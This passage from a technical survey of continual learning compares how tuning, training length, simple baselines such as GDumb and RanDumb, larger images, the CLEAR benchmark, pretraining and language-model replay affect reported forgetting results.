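| Replay | 45.4 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| iCaRL | 47.1 | 41.6 | 46.1 | 40.2 |
| BiC | 52.8 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| WA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| PODNet | 51.2 | 48.2 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 63.5 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
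| FOSTER | 60.0 | 58.6 | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| BEEF | 57.2 | failed | 65.5 | failed |
| MEMO | 60.7 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 50.6 |

With ten tasks, the source of the settings hardly mattered for most methods. Kendall's tau between the first two columns is 0.93 if we leave out BEEF, whose training broke down in some runs, and only one of the 28 pairs of methods changes order. With six tasks, tau falls to 0.64. BiC lost 19 points and dropped from above plain replay to below it, and MEMO lost 14. A ranking that holds in one configuration may therefore not hold in another, even on the same images.

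The case against the newer methods is weaker than Cha and Cho make it. In a larger test on ImageNet, they report that FOSTER and MEMO did worse on new classes than the older WA, BiC and PODNet, as measured by accuracy over all classes seen so far, averaged over the steps of the sequence. But FOSTER and MEMO had higher final accuracy than all three, at 61.5 and 61.9 per cent compared with 59.9 for WA, the best of the older three. Thirty random tries also search a method with many settings less thoroughly than one with few, and their appendix lists thirteen settings to choose for FOSTER and eight for Dynamically Expandable Representation.

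Tuning on another dataset still assumes that the experimenter knows how many tasks there will be. Some schemes instead adjust the settings during the task sequence, and *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compares them with schemes that fix the settings at the start.

### Width, optimiser and length of training

Studies disagree about whether wider networks forget less. On the two-task CIFAR-10 split, Ramasesh and colleagues varied the number of weights about tenfold in all three kinds of network and found that width had almost no effect on forgetting. Wider networks learned each task better but lost about the same percentage of their accuracy. This fits Graldi and colleagues' explanation that width helps only when it makes the hidden units change less. Ramasesh and colleagues trained for 30 passes at a fairly high learning rate, which gives the units plenty of time to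 change.

Graldi and colleagues also found that the best degree of change on Split CIFAR-10 was the same at every width. An experimenter could therefore find it on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, which takes far less compute than tuning the wide network directly.

The optimiser can matter as much as the method. In Hsu and colleagues' task-incremental test, plain training with Adagrad did about as well as EWC. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so a weight that had large gradients in earlier tasks takes smaller steps later. EWC's penalty has a similar effect, which probably explains why EWC had so little advantage.

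Training length varies far more than one would expect from papers on the same benchmark. A pair of MNIST digits has about 12,000 training images, so the published settings can be converted into weight updates per task.

| Study | Training per task | Updates per task |
|---|---|---|
| Iordache and colleagues | 3 passes, batches of 256 | about 140 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 4 passes, batches of 128 | about 375 |
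| van de Ven and colleagues | 2,000 batches of 128 | 2,000 |
| Bell and Lawrence | 1,000 passes, batches of 128 | about 94,000 |

All four trained on pairs of MNIST digits, and the longest training was more than 600 times as long as the shortest. Longer training can lower final accuracy, as it did for plain sequential training on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits, and a penalty strong enough for 140 updates may be too weak for 94,000. Training length can also differ between tasks. Cha and Cho gave every method without pretraining 200 passes over the first task and then tuned the length of training on later tasks, because recent methods do better with long training on the first task and shorter training on the rest.

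How training of a new output head begins also affects forgetting. The head's weights are random at first, so the early gradients it sends to the lower layers disturb features that the old tasks use. Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new head for up to five passes before letting the rest of the network change. This reduced forgetting in all three architectures, and the networks learned the second task about as well. A paper may leave this detail in its code.

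### What makes a result comparable

Korte and colleagues describe an experiment's outcome as depending jointly on the data stream, how it is divided, what the learner is allowed to see, and the learner itself, which earlier data in the stream has already shaped. If a paper omits any of these, readers can't tell whether its results differ from another paper's because of the method. The table gives an invented example of a sufficient description, for a class-incremental experiment on Split CIFAR-10.

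| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Grouping | the classes in each task, by name, for every run |
| Order | ten random orders, published as a list and the same for every method |
| Information | ten shared outputs; the method knows the boundaries in training but not the task at test time |
| Network | ResNet18 from random weights, with all layers training |
| Training | Adam, learning rate 0.001, batches of 128, 2,000 updates per task, new outputs not trained separately |
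| Memory | 200 old images, equal numbers per class |
| Tuning | 30 random settings for each method, including plain training, chosen on classes from another dataset |
| Scores | final accuracy, accuracy just after learning each task, and the spread over orders |

The spread across task orders deserves as much space as the average. For learning without forgetting on Fashion-MNIST, with six trainable blocks, Iordache and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7.7 points between orders. The standard error of the average is then 2.3 points for eleven orders and 4.4 for three. With only three orders, two methods that differ by three points could easily swap ranks. Running every method on the same orders and comparing them order by order removes the variation that the methods share.

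Task similarity is harder to report because it has no standard measure. Korte and colleagues reviewed the common benchmarks and found that the split ones specify how they form tasks but not how similar those tasks are. If a paper lists the classes in each task, readers can at least see whether its version of Split CIFAR-10 puts cats and dogs in the same task. Until a standard measure exists, researchers can test several groupings and report whether the ranking of methods changes.

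## What simple baselines score

Readers cannot tell from the reported scores and settings how much continual learning a test requires. One way to find out is to run a method that carries little more than a few stored images or averages from one task to the next. If it scores as well as the specialised methods, a good score on that test is weak evidence of continual learning. Two such baselines, GDumb and RanDumb, beat most specialised methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

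### Training a new network on a small memory

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) introduced a baseline of the same name, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". The method stores up to k images, with a quota for each class equal to k divided by the number of classes seen so far. It keeps an arriving image if its class is new or below the quota, deleting a random image from the largest class if the memory is full. GDumb trains a network only when predictions are needed, starting from random weights and using only the stored images, and later discards it. In a task-incremental test, it ignores the outputs for classes outside the given task.

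On Split MNIST, a memory of 500 images holds 250 each of 0 and 1 after the first task, 125 of each digit after the second, and 50 of each after the fifth. The network used for the final test has never trained on a sequence of tasks, so no weights have been overwritten. The usual formula would still give a forgetting score above zero, because accuracy on 0 and 1 falls as their share of the memory shrinks and the number of possible answers grows.

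The table gives final accuracy in per cent on class-incremental tests with two classes per task. Selective replay refers to MIR, a method that replays the stored images whose loss would increase most after the next update.

| Dataset | Images stored | GDumb | Ordinary replay | Selective replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 91.9 | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 45.8 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
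| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 61.3 | 41.3 | 47.6 |

The MNIST stream in this test had only 1,000 images per task. The replay methods trained on all 5,000 images and GDumb on 500, but GDumb scored higher in every row, so the other 4,500 images gave the replay methods no measurable benefit. This suggests that, in general, the difference between a replay method's score and GDumb's, with the same memory and a similar network, is a rough estimate of what the method gained from the images it did not keep.

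Prabhu, Torr and Dokania also ran GDumb on an unbalanced stream in which the tasks overlapped. It scored 88.9 per cent on MNIST with 300 stored images and 45.8 on CIFAR-10 with 500, the same as on the balanced streams, because its sampler produces a balanced memory from either kind of stream. The best competing method scored 78.0 and 29.6.

On MNIST, the choice of network matters as much as memory size. The first row of this table comes from the paper's appendix.

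| Images stored | Network | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | small convolutional network | 97.2 |
| 300 | fully connected, 100 units per layer | 88.9 |
| 500 | fully connected, 100 units per layer | 90.0 |
| 500 | fully connected, 400 units per layer | 91.9 |
| 4,400 | fully connected, 400 units per layer | 97.8 |

Twenty-five examples of each digit are therefore enough for 97 per cent. The last row uses the same set-up as Hsu and colleagues' Split MNIST test, where replay with 4,400 stored images reached 95.6 per cent and joint training reached 97.5. In the task-incremental version, GDumb reached 99.8 per cent, 0.1 percentage points above the best of the nine other methods compared.

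GDumb does badly when the memory is too small for the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks with 2,000 stored images, it finished at 24.1 per cent, compared with 42.9 for iCaRL and 46.9 for BiC. Both of those methods could make many passes over each task, so they benefited from images that GDumb discarded. In another CIFAR-100 test, which starts with 50 classes and adds one at a time, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report 58.4 per cent for GDumb, averaged over the steps, and 47.1 for BiC. The memory again held only 20 images per class, so this is hard to reconcile with the first result. GDumb may have done better because its network was pretrained on the first 50 classes, which the test allows.

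### Random features and running averages

GDumb still needs stored images. RanDumb, from Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, stores none, and its features come from a random number generator. Before any data arrive, it draws D random vectors ω₁ to ω_D from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2γ. It then turns each image x, a list of pixel values, into a longer list:

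φ(x) = (1 ÷ √D) × [cos(ω₁ · x), sin(ω₁ · x), …, cos(ω_D · x), sin(ω_D · x)]

These features measure how close two images are. Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the overlap between two images x and z is

φ(x) · φ(z) = the average over d of cos[ω_d · (x − z)] ≈ exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

This value is 1 for two identical images and falls toward 0 as the images get farther apart. A linear classifier on these features can separate classes with curved boundaries in the original pixel space.

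RanDumb then looks at each training image once and updates two things. One is the mean of the features for that image's class c, where n is the number of images of the class so far:

m(c) ← m(c) + [φ(x) − m(c)] ÷ n

The other is a single covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. To classify an image, RanDumb picks the class with the smallest value of

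[φ(x) − m(c)]ᵀ (S + εI)⁻¹ [φ(x) − m(c)]

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where all images vary a lot.

RanDumb cannot forget in the usual sense. Training on a 9 does not change the mean for 1, and S is built from sums over all the images, which are the same in any order. Training on the digits in sequence therefore produces the same classifier as training on them mixed together. Accuracy on the 1s can still fall when the 7s are added, but a RanDumb trained on both from the start would make the same errors.

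Each part raises the score. The random projection in the third row comes from another method, RanPAC, and sets negative outputs to zero.

| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean on raw pixels | 82.0 | 27.7 |
| With the covariance matrix | 88.0 | 41.6 |
| With the covariance matrix and a simpler random projection | 95.2 | 48.8 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 |

For CIFAR-10, RanDumb also uses a mirror image of each photograph, which accounts for 3.1 points of its score. Even the simplest classifiers score well on digits. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) reports 84.9 per cent for a linear model trained on the raw pixels of all the digits at once, and uses this score as the reference for its Split MNIST test.

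### One class at a time, one pass over the data

Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) designed a particularly strict comparison in *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*, with one class per task and a single pass over the data. Their method, PEC, trains a small student network for each class to copy the outputs of a fixed random teacher network on images of that class. PEC assigns a test image to the class whose student copies the teacher best. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues reused these results and added GDumb and RanDumb.

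| Method | Images stored | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| EWC | 0 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary replay | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 |
| GDumb | 500 | 91.0 | 50.7 |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3 | 58.9 |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3 | 55.6 |
| Joint training, one pass | all | 97.2 | 74.2 |
| Joint training, 50 passes | all | 98.3 | 93.3 |

The figures in the joint training rows come from Zając and colleagues. The RanDumb paper lists 98.3 per cent on MNIST as the one-pass result, but this appears to be the 50-pass figure. If so, RanDumb beats a network that sees all the digits once in mixed order and ties with one that sees them 50 times. That network is small, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and a ResNet18 reaches 99.2 per cent on MNIST.

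RanDumb fixes its features before it processes any digits, so a high class-incremental score on MNIST does not show that a method learned useful features continually. None of the continual learning methods in van de Ven and colleagues' or Hsu and colleagues' Split MNIST comparisons reached RanDumb's 98.3 per cent. Their scores still show how well those methods limit forgetting in a network that learns its own features, which may matter on harder data where random features fail.

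CIFAR-10 leaves more room to improve on RanDumb, which reaches 71 per cent of the one-pass network's margin above chance and 55 per cent of the 50-pass network's. Any method that beats it by a lot has probably learned something about photographs. None of the eight specialised replay methods in the comparison beat it, and none scored above 43.2 per cent. PEC beat RanDumb, but it trains each class's student network separately, so it cannot use what it learned from cats to recognise dogs. Its lead is evidence that learned features help, but not that they improve as tasks accumulate.

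Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10 at once, and it scored three points below RanDumb, which uses random features. A continual learner with the same architecture would probably also score below RanDumb, even if it forgot nothing.

### Objections to the comparison

GDumb has to store data, which some settings forbid. Zając and colleagues therefore consider it an advantage for a method to work without a memory, and *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for continual learning, lists privacy risk and storage among the drawbacks of replay. RanDumb and PEC keep no images, so this objection does not apply to them.

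RanDumb uses a lot of memory, though. With 25,000 features, its covariance matrix has 625 million entries. The matrix is symmetric, so only half need storing, but at four bytes each they still take 1.25 gigabytes, about eight times as much as all of CIFAR-10's training images. With 1,000 features, the matrix takes two megabytes, as much as about 650 CIFAR-10 images. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues found that cutting the features to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on MNIST and 10.4 on CIFAR-10, to 94.7 and 45.2 per cent. GDumb does about as well as this smaller version on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, and better on MNIST with 250. RanDumb's advantage is therefore clearest where the rules forbid keeping images but allow large tables of statistics.

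A second objection is that GDumb saves storage but needs more computing. In the appendix, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania varied the number of passes over the memory. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images and a compact convolutional network, accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent after eight passes to 47.5 after 512. The longer run processes 256,000 images, about five times as many as one pass over the full training set. MNIST needs much less computing, since 64 passes over 250 digits process 16,000 images, about a quarter of its training set.

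GDumb is still fast if someone needs predictions only once. In one timing test, it trained in 60 seconds, compared with 105 for plain sequential training, 250 for EWC and 5,238 for GEM, even though the other three ran on a faster graphics processor. GEM was slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every update, even though it processes each new image only once. But if a system had to make predictions after each of ten tasks, GDumb would have to train ten times, which could take up to ten minutes, longer than EWC.

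Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forget Forgetting* that computing is the cost that matters in practice. They estimate that a machine with eight graphics processors costs over $30 an hour, while a terabyte of storage costs under $25 a month. At that storage price, keeping all of CIFAR-10 costs less than half a cent a month. They therefore study a learner that can store much of its old data but has too little computing to retrain from scratch. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, ordinary replay with a large enough memory beat more elaborate methods and used much less computing. Forgetting shrank as the memory grew, but the network became worse at learning new classes, probably because old images dominated each batch. Resetting the weights before each task restored its ability to learn. GDumb also resets the weights, but it discards everything the network has learned and retrains from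 scratch, which takes more computing as the memory grows.

The single pass also puts deep networks at a disadvantage. Joint training on CIFAR-10 scores 19 points higher after 50 passes than after one, while RanDumb gains nothing from a second pass because its averages would not change. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues accept that their findings apply to tests with a single pass or little storage. But extra passes don't always reverse the result. When Zając and colleagues trained for longer, PEC still beat ordinary replay in every case and a stronger replay method, DER++, in most cases. On CIFAR-100, RanDumb scored 28.6 per cent, while the best of four methods that store no images scored 24.6 per cent despite unlimited passes over each task.

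The strongest objection is to the one-class tasks, because an ordinary classifier learns by comparing classes and a batch with a single class has nothing to compare. The clearest example is the "labels trick", which limits the loss to the classes in the batch. When the batch has one class, that class has a probability of 1 whatever the weights are, so the slope p(k) − y(k) is zero and the weights never change. The labels trick scored 10.9 per cent on MNIST with one class per task and 38.3 per cent with two.

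Replay also gains from larger tasks. With 500 stored images, Zając and colleagues measured 57.5 per cent accuracy for ordinary replay on CIFAR-10 with two classes per task, up from 40.6 with one class per task and slightly above RanDumb's 55.6. The RanDumb paper's tables for two-class tasks put RanDumb much further ahead of replay, because they copy the replay scores from other papers. One table gives ordinary replay 43.8 per cent with 1,000 stored images, about 14 points lower than Zając and colleagues measured with half the memory. Poorly tuned competing methods can make a simple baseline look too good, and this probably explains much of the difference, since Zając and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, batch size and image augmentation for each method and dataset.

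The two papers also report different scores for GDumb on CIFAR-10 with a memory of 500 images, 45.8 and 50.7 per cent, although its memory should be equivalent in both. At 1,000 images GDumb scores 61.2 per cent and overtakes RanDumb, so which baseline scores higher depends on how much memory the test allows.

### MNIST with a restricted memory

Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, tried to make the MNIST tests harder while keeping them small. They first showed that replay makes Permuted MNIST easy. A network that retrained on only 200 images from each old task kept high accuracy without any other protection against forgetting. When it retrained on images from only the two most recent old tasks, accuracy fell below 60 per cent, however many images it had from each. All their methods did well on Split MNIST when each pair of digits had its own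 output head, as in Farquhar and Gal's test.

Their harder versions require a single shared head and limit which old images a method may keep. In PermutedMNIST-Hard, a method may keep 200 images from each of the two most recent old tasks. In SplitMNIST-Hard, it may keep 40 images from the most recent old task only. The SplitMNIST-Hard test is domain-incremental, meaning the model must classify each image as the first or second digit of its pair, so chance is 50 per cent. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the last task.

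| Method | PermutedMNIST-Hard, 10 tasks | SplitMNIST-Hard, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 40 | 57 |
| Training with the permitted old images | 51 | 59 |
| VCL | 78 | 64 |
| VCL with stored images | 81 | 62 |
| UCB | 83 | 75 |
| UCB with the new objective | 88 | 80 |

UCB is a method related to VCL that changes uncertain weights faster than certain ones. VCL keeps the distribution over the weights close to its most recent earlier version. The new objective keeps it close to several earlier versions, so one bad estimate does less damage. VCL with this objective reached 89 per cent on the scrambled digits.

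The harder tests show differences between methods that the usual versions cannot, but their scores also depend on which digits share a label. VCL's average accuracy on SplitMNIST-Hard went from 87 per cent after two tasks to 66 after three, 82 after four and 64 after five. Melo and colleagues suggest that the network relies on simple shapes. The round 0 is labelled "first" and the partly round 5 is labelled "second", so learning the third pair damages the first. The round 6 is labelled "first", so learning the fourth pair repairs some of the damage. The straight lines of 1, 4 and 7 have the same effect. Other pairings would produce different dips in accuracy.

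The limit on old images is also unusual. A learner with room for 400 images would normally spread them over all the old tasks, but PermutedMNIST-Hard makes it discard images from all but the last two. That could model a rule that requires deleting data after a set time, but not a shortage of storage.

The restriction rules out GDumb, whose memory would contain nothing from the early tasks, but it does not affect methods that store no images, such as RanDumb. Melo and colleagues did not test RanDumb. On SplitMNIST-Hard, it could keep a separate mean for each digit during training, then report whether the nearest mean's digit is first or second in its pair. Identifying the digit correctly always gives the right answer, so RanDumb should score at least the 98.3 per cent it gets on the ten-way test, unless the single-head rule forbids separate means. On PermutedMNIST-Hard, it would need 100 means,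 one for each digit under each pixel ordering, and its ten-way score does not predict how well they would work.

### Later baselines

Researchers have since applied both baselines to other kinds of data. *Efficient Online Continual Learning in Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) compares GDumb with other methods on motion-sensor data and calls it a strong check on whether a new method improves anything. The paper says GDumb stores the most recent data, but GDumb ignores new images of a class that has reached its quota. A version that kept the latest data would be a much weaker baseline on a sequence of tasks, because its memory would hold mostly data from the last task.

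*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) applies random features to graphs, which are data made of linked items. It reports that only a few continual learning papers had used random features, all of them on images. Graph researchers also have fewer options because pretrained networks that can handle graphs with different kinds of input are hard to get. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) classifies images by adding a random projection to a pretrained network and calculating the output weights with an exact formula, much as RanDumb does from pixels.

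## Whether results carry over to larger images and larger models

RanDumb classifies digits almost perfectly without learning any features, so a method's success on MNIST is weak evidence that it would work on detailed photographs. Researchers have repeated many of the small-image experiments on larger images, photographs sorted by date, and language models.

### What small images leave out

CIFAR-100 is the usual next step after CIFAR-10, but it adds only classes, and its images are just as small. The table compares it with larger sets. The sizes come from *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025), except those for the time-ordered photographs in the last row, which come from *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026).

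| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 for training |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 for training |
| ImageNet-Subset | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 100 | about 130,000 for training |
| CLEAR (100-class version) | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 100 | about 109,000 for each of ten years |

Shrinking an image from 224 to 32 pixels a side merges each block of 49 pixels into one. Details narrower than about seven pixels, such as the texture of fur or the lettering on a truck, blur into their surroundings. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also have blank backgrounds and show every object in a standard position. Ordinary photographs usually show ships on water and buses on streets, so a network may recognise a class partly by its setting. Training it later on other objects in the same setting could then disturb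 what it learned.

The usual tests on small datasets also leave out gradual change, and in most of them old classes never reappear. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) attributes several problems with class-incremental tests to this lack of repetition, but still considers the tests useful for quick experiments.

Image size also changes how much memory replay needs. *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) reports that 2,000 uncompressed images take 6.2 megabytes on CIFAR-100 and 375 on a 100-class ImageNet set, at 256 by 256 pixels per image. The ResNet18 network takes about 45 megabytes in both cases. EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, or about 90 megabytes. The same memory would hold about 29,000 CIFAR-100 images, more than half the training set, but only about 480 ImageNet images, fewer than five per class. Hsu and colleagues' argument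 that EWC saves no memory compared with replay is therefore much weaker for large images, although compressing the images would restore part of replay's advantage.

The method in that paper replays generated activations instead of images. It did much better than iCaRL, which stores images, on ImageNet-Subset with five and ten tasks, but slightly worse than another image-storing method on CIFAR-100 with 25 tasks. The paper suggests that features learned from low-resolution images may be poorer. This is only a possible explanation, because the two comparisons also differ in the number of tasks and the competing method.

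### More classes and mixed datasets

Regularisation methods also fail on larger images when all classes compete. *Subspace Distillation for Continual Learning* (2023) compares online EWC and synaptic intelligence with replay on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and replay scores much higher in the class-incremental tests. The good task-incremental scores of regularisation methods carry over less well. They are high on MNIST but notably lower on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, even though the network is told the task. The penalty still helps on these two harder datasets, as it did in van de Ven's comparison on task-incremental Split CIFAR-10.

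Liu and Chang show that the class-incremental failure can be partly fixed. Their corrected EWC reverses the signs of the output scores when it computes importance. They tested it without stored images on three versions of class-incremental CIFAR-100, each with a large first task. Ordinary EWC averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy on the easiest version and 19.6 on the hardest, while the corrected method averaged 63.8 and 53.5. iCaRL, which stored 20 images per old class, reached 58.6 and 50.5.

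This looks inconsistent with De Haan and colleagues' finding that a better estimate of importance did not make EWC work on Split MNIST. The large first task may explain the difference, because it lets the network compare many classes directly and learn varied features, which a good penalty can then preserve. A first task with only the digits 0 and 1 leaves much less to preserve. The score also averages accuracy over every step of the sequence, including the first, when no method has forgotten anything. A test with small tasks of equal size would show whether the correction also helps the network compare classes from different tasks.

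Replay has its own difficulty with many classes, because a memory of fixed size holds fewer images of each. *Subspace Distillation* describes a Tiny ImageNet test with a memory of 100 images. By the last task the network has seen 180 earlier classes, so at least 80 have no stored image. On Split MNIST the same memory would hold ten images of every digit.

Researchers have also tested sequences made from several datasets. One uses ten classes each from MNIST, Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with 500 training images per class and every image resized to 64 by 64 pixels. The sequence can run from the easiest dataset to the hardest or the reverse. The table gives the class-incremental accuracy of a small convolutional network in per cent, averaged over all steps of the sequence.

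| Method | Easiest dataset first | Hardest dataset first |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Learning without forgetting | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 55.8 | 35.1 |
| GEM | 57.2 | 29.7 |
| Replay of 200 stored images | 75.5 | 55.0 |

The ranking resembles the one on Split MNIST, except that replaying generated images no longer works as well as replaying stored ones, presumably because photographs are harder to generate than digits. Replay got this far ahead with under one per cent of the 30,000 training images. EWC did badly even in the task-incremental version, scoring 39.5 per cent when the easiest dataset came first and 34.0 per cent when the hardest did.

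Part of the large apparent benefit of starting with easy data comes from the scoring. The score averages 21 accuracies, because the network is tested after each of six steps on every dataset seen so far. MNIST supplies six of these accuracies if it comes first but only one if it comes last. A network that learned and forgot equally in both orders would therefore score higher with MNIST first.

### Photographs in order of date

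Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, built a test from images that reflect real changes over time. They sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs by upload date, from 2004 to 2014, and divided them into eleven periods of about 700,000 each. Ten classes are things whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay, and an eleventh contains images that match none of these. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, selected candidates for each class, and paid workers removed the wrong ones, about a fifth of the total. Each period except the first has 300 labelled photographs per class. The classes stay the same while the images change, so the test is domain-incremental.

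The change is slow. A classifier trained on the first labelled period scored 90 per cent on images from that period and 82 per cent on images from the last one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the sequence. The first three columns are for a ResNet18 trained from random weights, and the last is for a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network.

| Method | Current period | Earlier periods | Next period | Current period, pretrained |
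|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 76.6 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 91.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 77.8 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 91.6 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 91.7 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 68.9 | 64.3 | 85.5 |

In Lin and colleagues' results, EWC trails replay by less than a point on the current period and by three points on earlier ones. Van de Ven and colleagues found a gap of 31 points on the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST. The gap is probably smaller in Lin and colleagues' results because a camera from 2010 shares both features and label with one from 2005, so training on the new one mostly reinforces the old answer. In Split MNIST, a 2 shares its label with a 0, which looks quite different. Accuracy on earlier periods is about the same as on the current one, or higher, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Lin and colleagues did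 not include plain sequential training, which would have shown how much of this accuracy is due to the methods.

GDumb, which beat ordinary replay on MNIST and CIFAR-10, comes last here by about ten points. It trains a new network for each period on the 2,310 images in its memory, while the other methods have trained on about 23,100 images by the end. The extra images evidently helped, because old photographs are still useful for learning to classify new ones. In their supplement, Lin and colleagues found that continuing to train the old network always beat training a new one from scratch.

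Which old images to store also depends on the kind of change. Lin and colleagues trained the linear classifier only on the memory, and varied how strongly the memory favoured recent images. An ordinary reservoir, which keeps all periods in equal proportion, gave 89.5 per cent accuracy on the current period. Accepting new images at five times the usual rate raised this to 91.5 per cent. Part of this gain must come from training the classifier only on the memory, since a memory with few recent images gives it little new data to learn from.

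Most experiments test on images drawn from the same source as the training images, which overstates how accurate every method will be on later images, as the "next period" column shows. For networks trained from random weights, accuracy fell by about two points on photographs from the following period. Lin and colleagues recommend testing each network on the next period's images and then training on those same images. This way no labelled photograph is permanently held out of training, and EWC's next-period accuracy rises from 74.3 to 77.1 per cent because it has more images to learn from. But it leaves no unseen images from old periods with which to measure forgetting.

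CLEAR still doesn't test a learner whose behaviour affects what it sees next. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that CLEAR's images form a fixed collection with supplied labels. A robot that avoids a room because it once failed there gets no new data about the room, and neither CLEAR nor a sequence of digits can reproduce this effect.

### Starting from a pretrained network

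Pretraining means training a network on a large, general collection before the test sequence begins. Lin and colleagues pretrained a ResNet50 on the 700,000 unlabelled photographs from CLEAR's first period, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs. Every method in the table gained 14 to 20 points, and the gap between the best and worst of the first four shrank from 1.8 points to 0.1. Part of the gain may come from the larger network, since the runs without pretraining used a ResNet18.

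Pretrained networks also seem to forget less as they grow. The main evidence is a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues, which *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises. They suggested that larger models' internal representations of different classes are closer to right angles. Activations at right angles have no overlap, so training on one class has little effect on the scores of the other. Larger networks have more room for such arrangements. Two random directions among 100 units typically have an overlap of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0.01 among 10,000 units.

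Graldi and colleagues report that this benefit of size did not appear in networks trained from scratch. Width also made almost no difference in the earlier two-task CIFAR-10 experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues. Results on small networks trained from random weights are therefore a poor guide to how much a large pretrained network will forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar case for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and warns that conclusions from training from scratch may not generalise.

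A pretrained network may do well on a sequence because it learned the classes in pretraining. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and kinds of ship and truck, so a network pretrained on it has little to learn from CIFAR-10 except which label goes with which group of features. This probably explains why plain sequential training did as well as EWC on De Haan and colleagues' pretrained network. Accuracy in such an experiment mostly measures the overlap between the pretraining data and the test images.

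Lin and colleagues limited the overlap between pretraining data and their CLEAR benchmark by pretraining only on photographs from before the first labelled period. But they used CLIP to select the photographs for each class, so a method that starts from CLIP's features would have an advantage on CLEAR. With large language models, the overlap is usually impossible to check. Korte and colleagues note that a model's starting state inherits the properties of its pretraining data, which developers often don't disclose. Two models trained on the same sequence may therefore differ in how much of it their pretraining data already covered.

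### Forgetting in language models

Companies routinely continue to train a language model on new material, such as computer code or mathematics. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied what the model then loses, and found that replay works here too, without stored data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so it can write text that resembles its training data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task, had the copy generate text, and trained the model on

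total loss = loss on the new text + λ × difference from the old model's predictions on the generated text

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) ln[p(k) ÷ q(k)], where p(k) is the old model's probability for token k and q(k) is the new model's. It is zero when the two models agree. If the old model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. Learning without Forgetting uses a similar penalty, but on the new task's data, which provide less information about the old answers.

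They first tried this on a model with two million weights that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Accuracy on each old task collapsed with plain training, but the model forgot nothing with generated replay. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, on some 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Plain training lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the penalty almost entirely prevented this. Unlike an image classifier, a language model needs no separate generator for this kind of replay.

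Replay could not prevent forgetting when the model was already full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store two to four bits of information per weight, so a model with six million weights can hold at most about three megabytes. They trained one of this size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per weight, and then taught it Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without that loss. Split MNIST cannot show this limit with the usual networks, because they reach 98 per cent in joint training and so have room for all ten digits.

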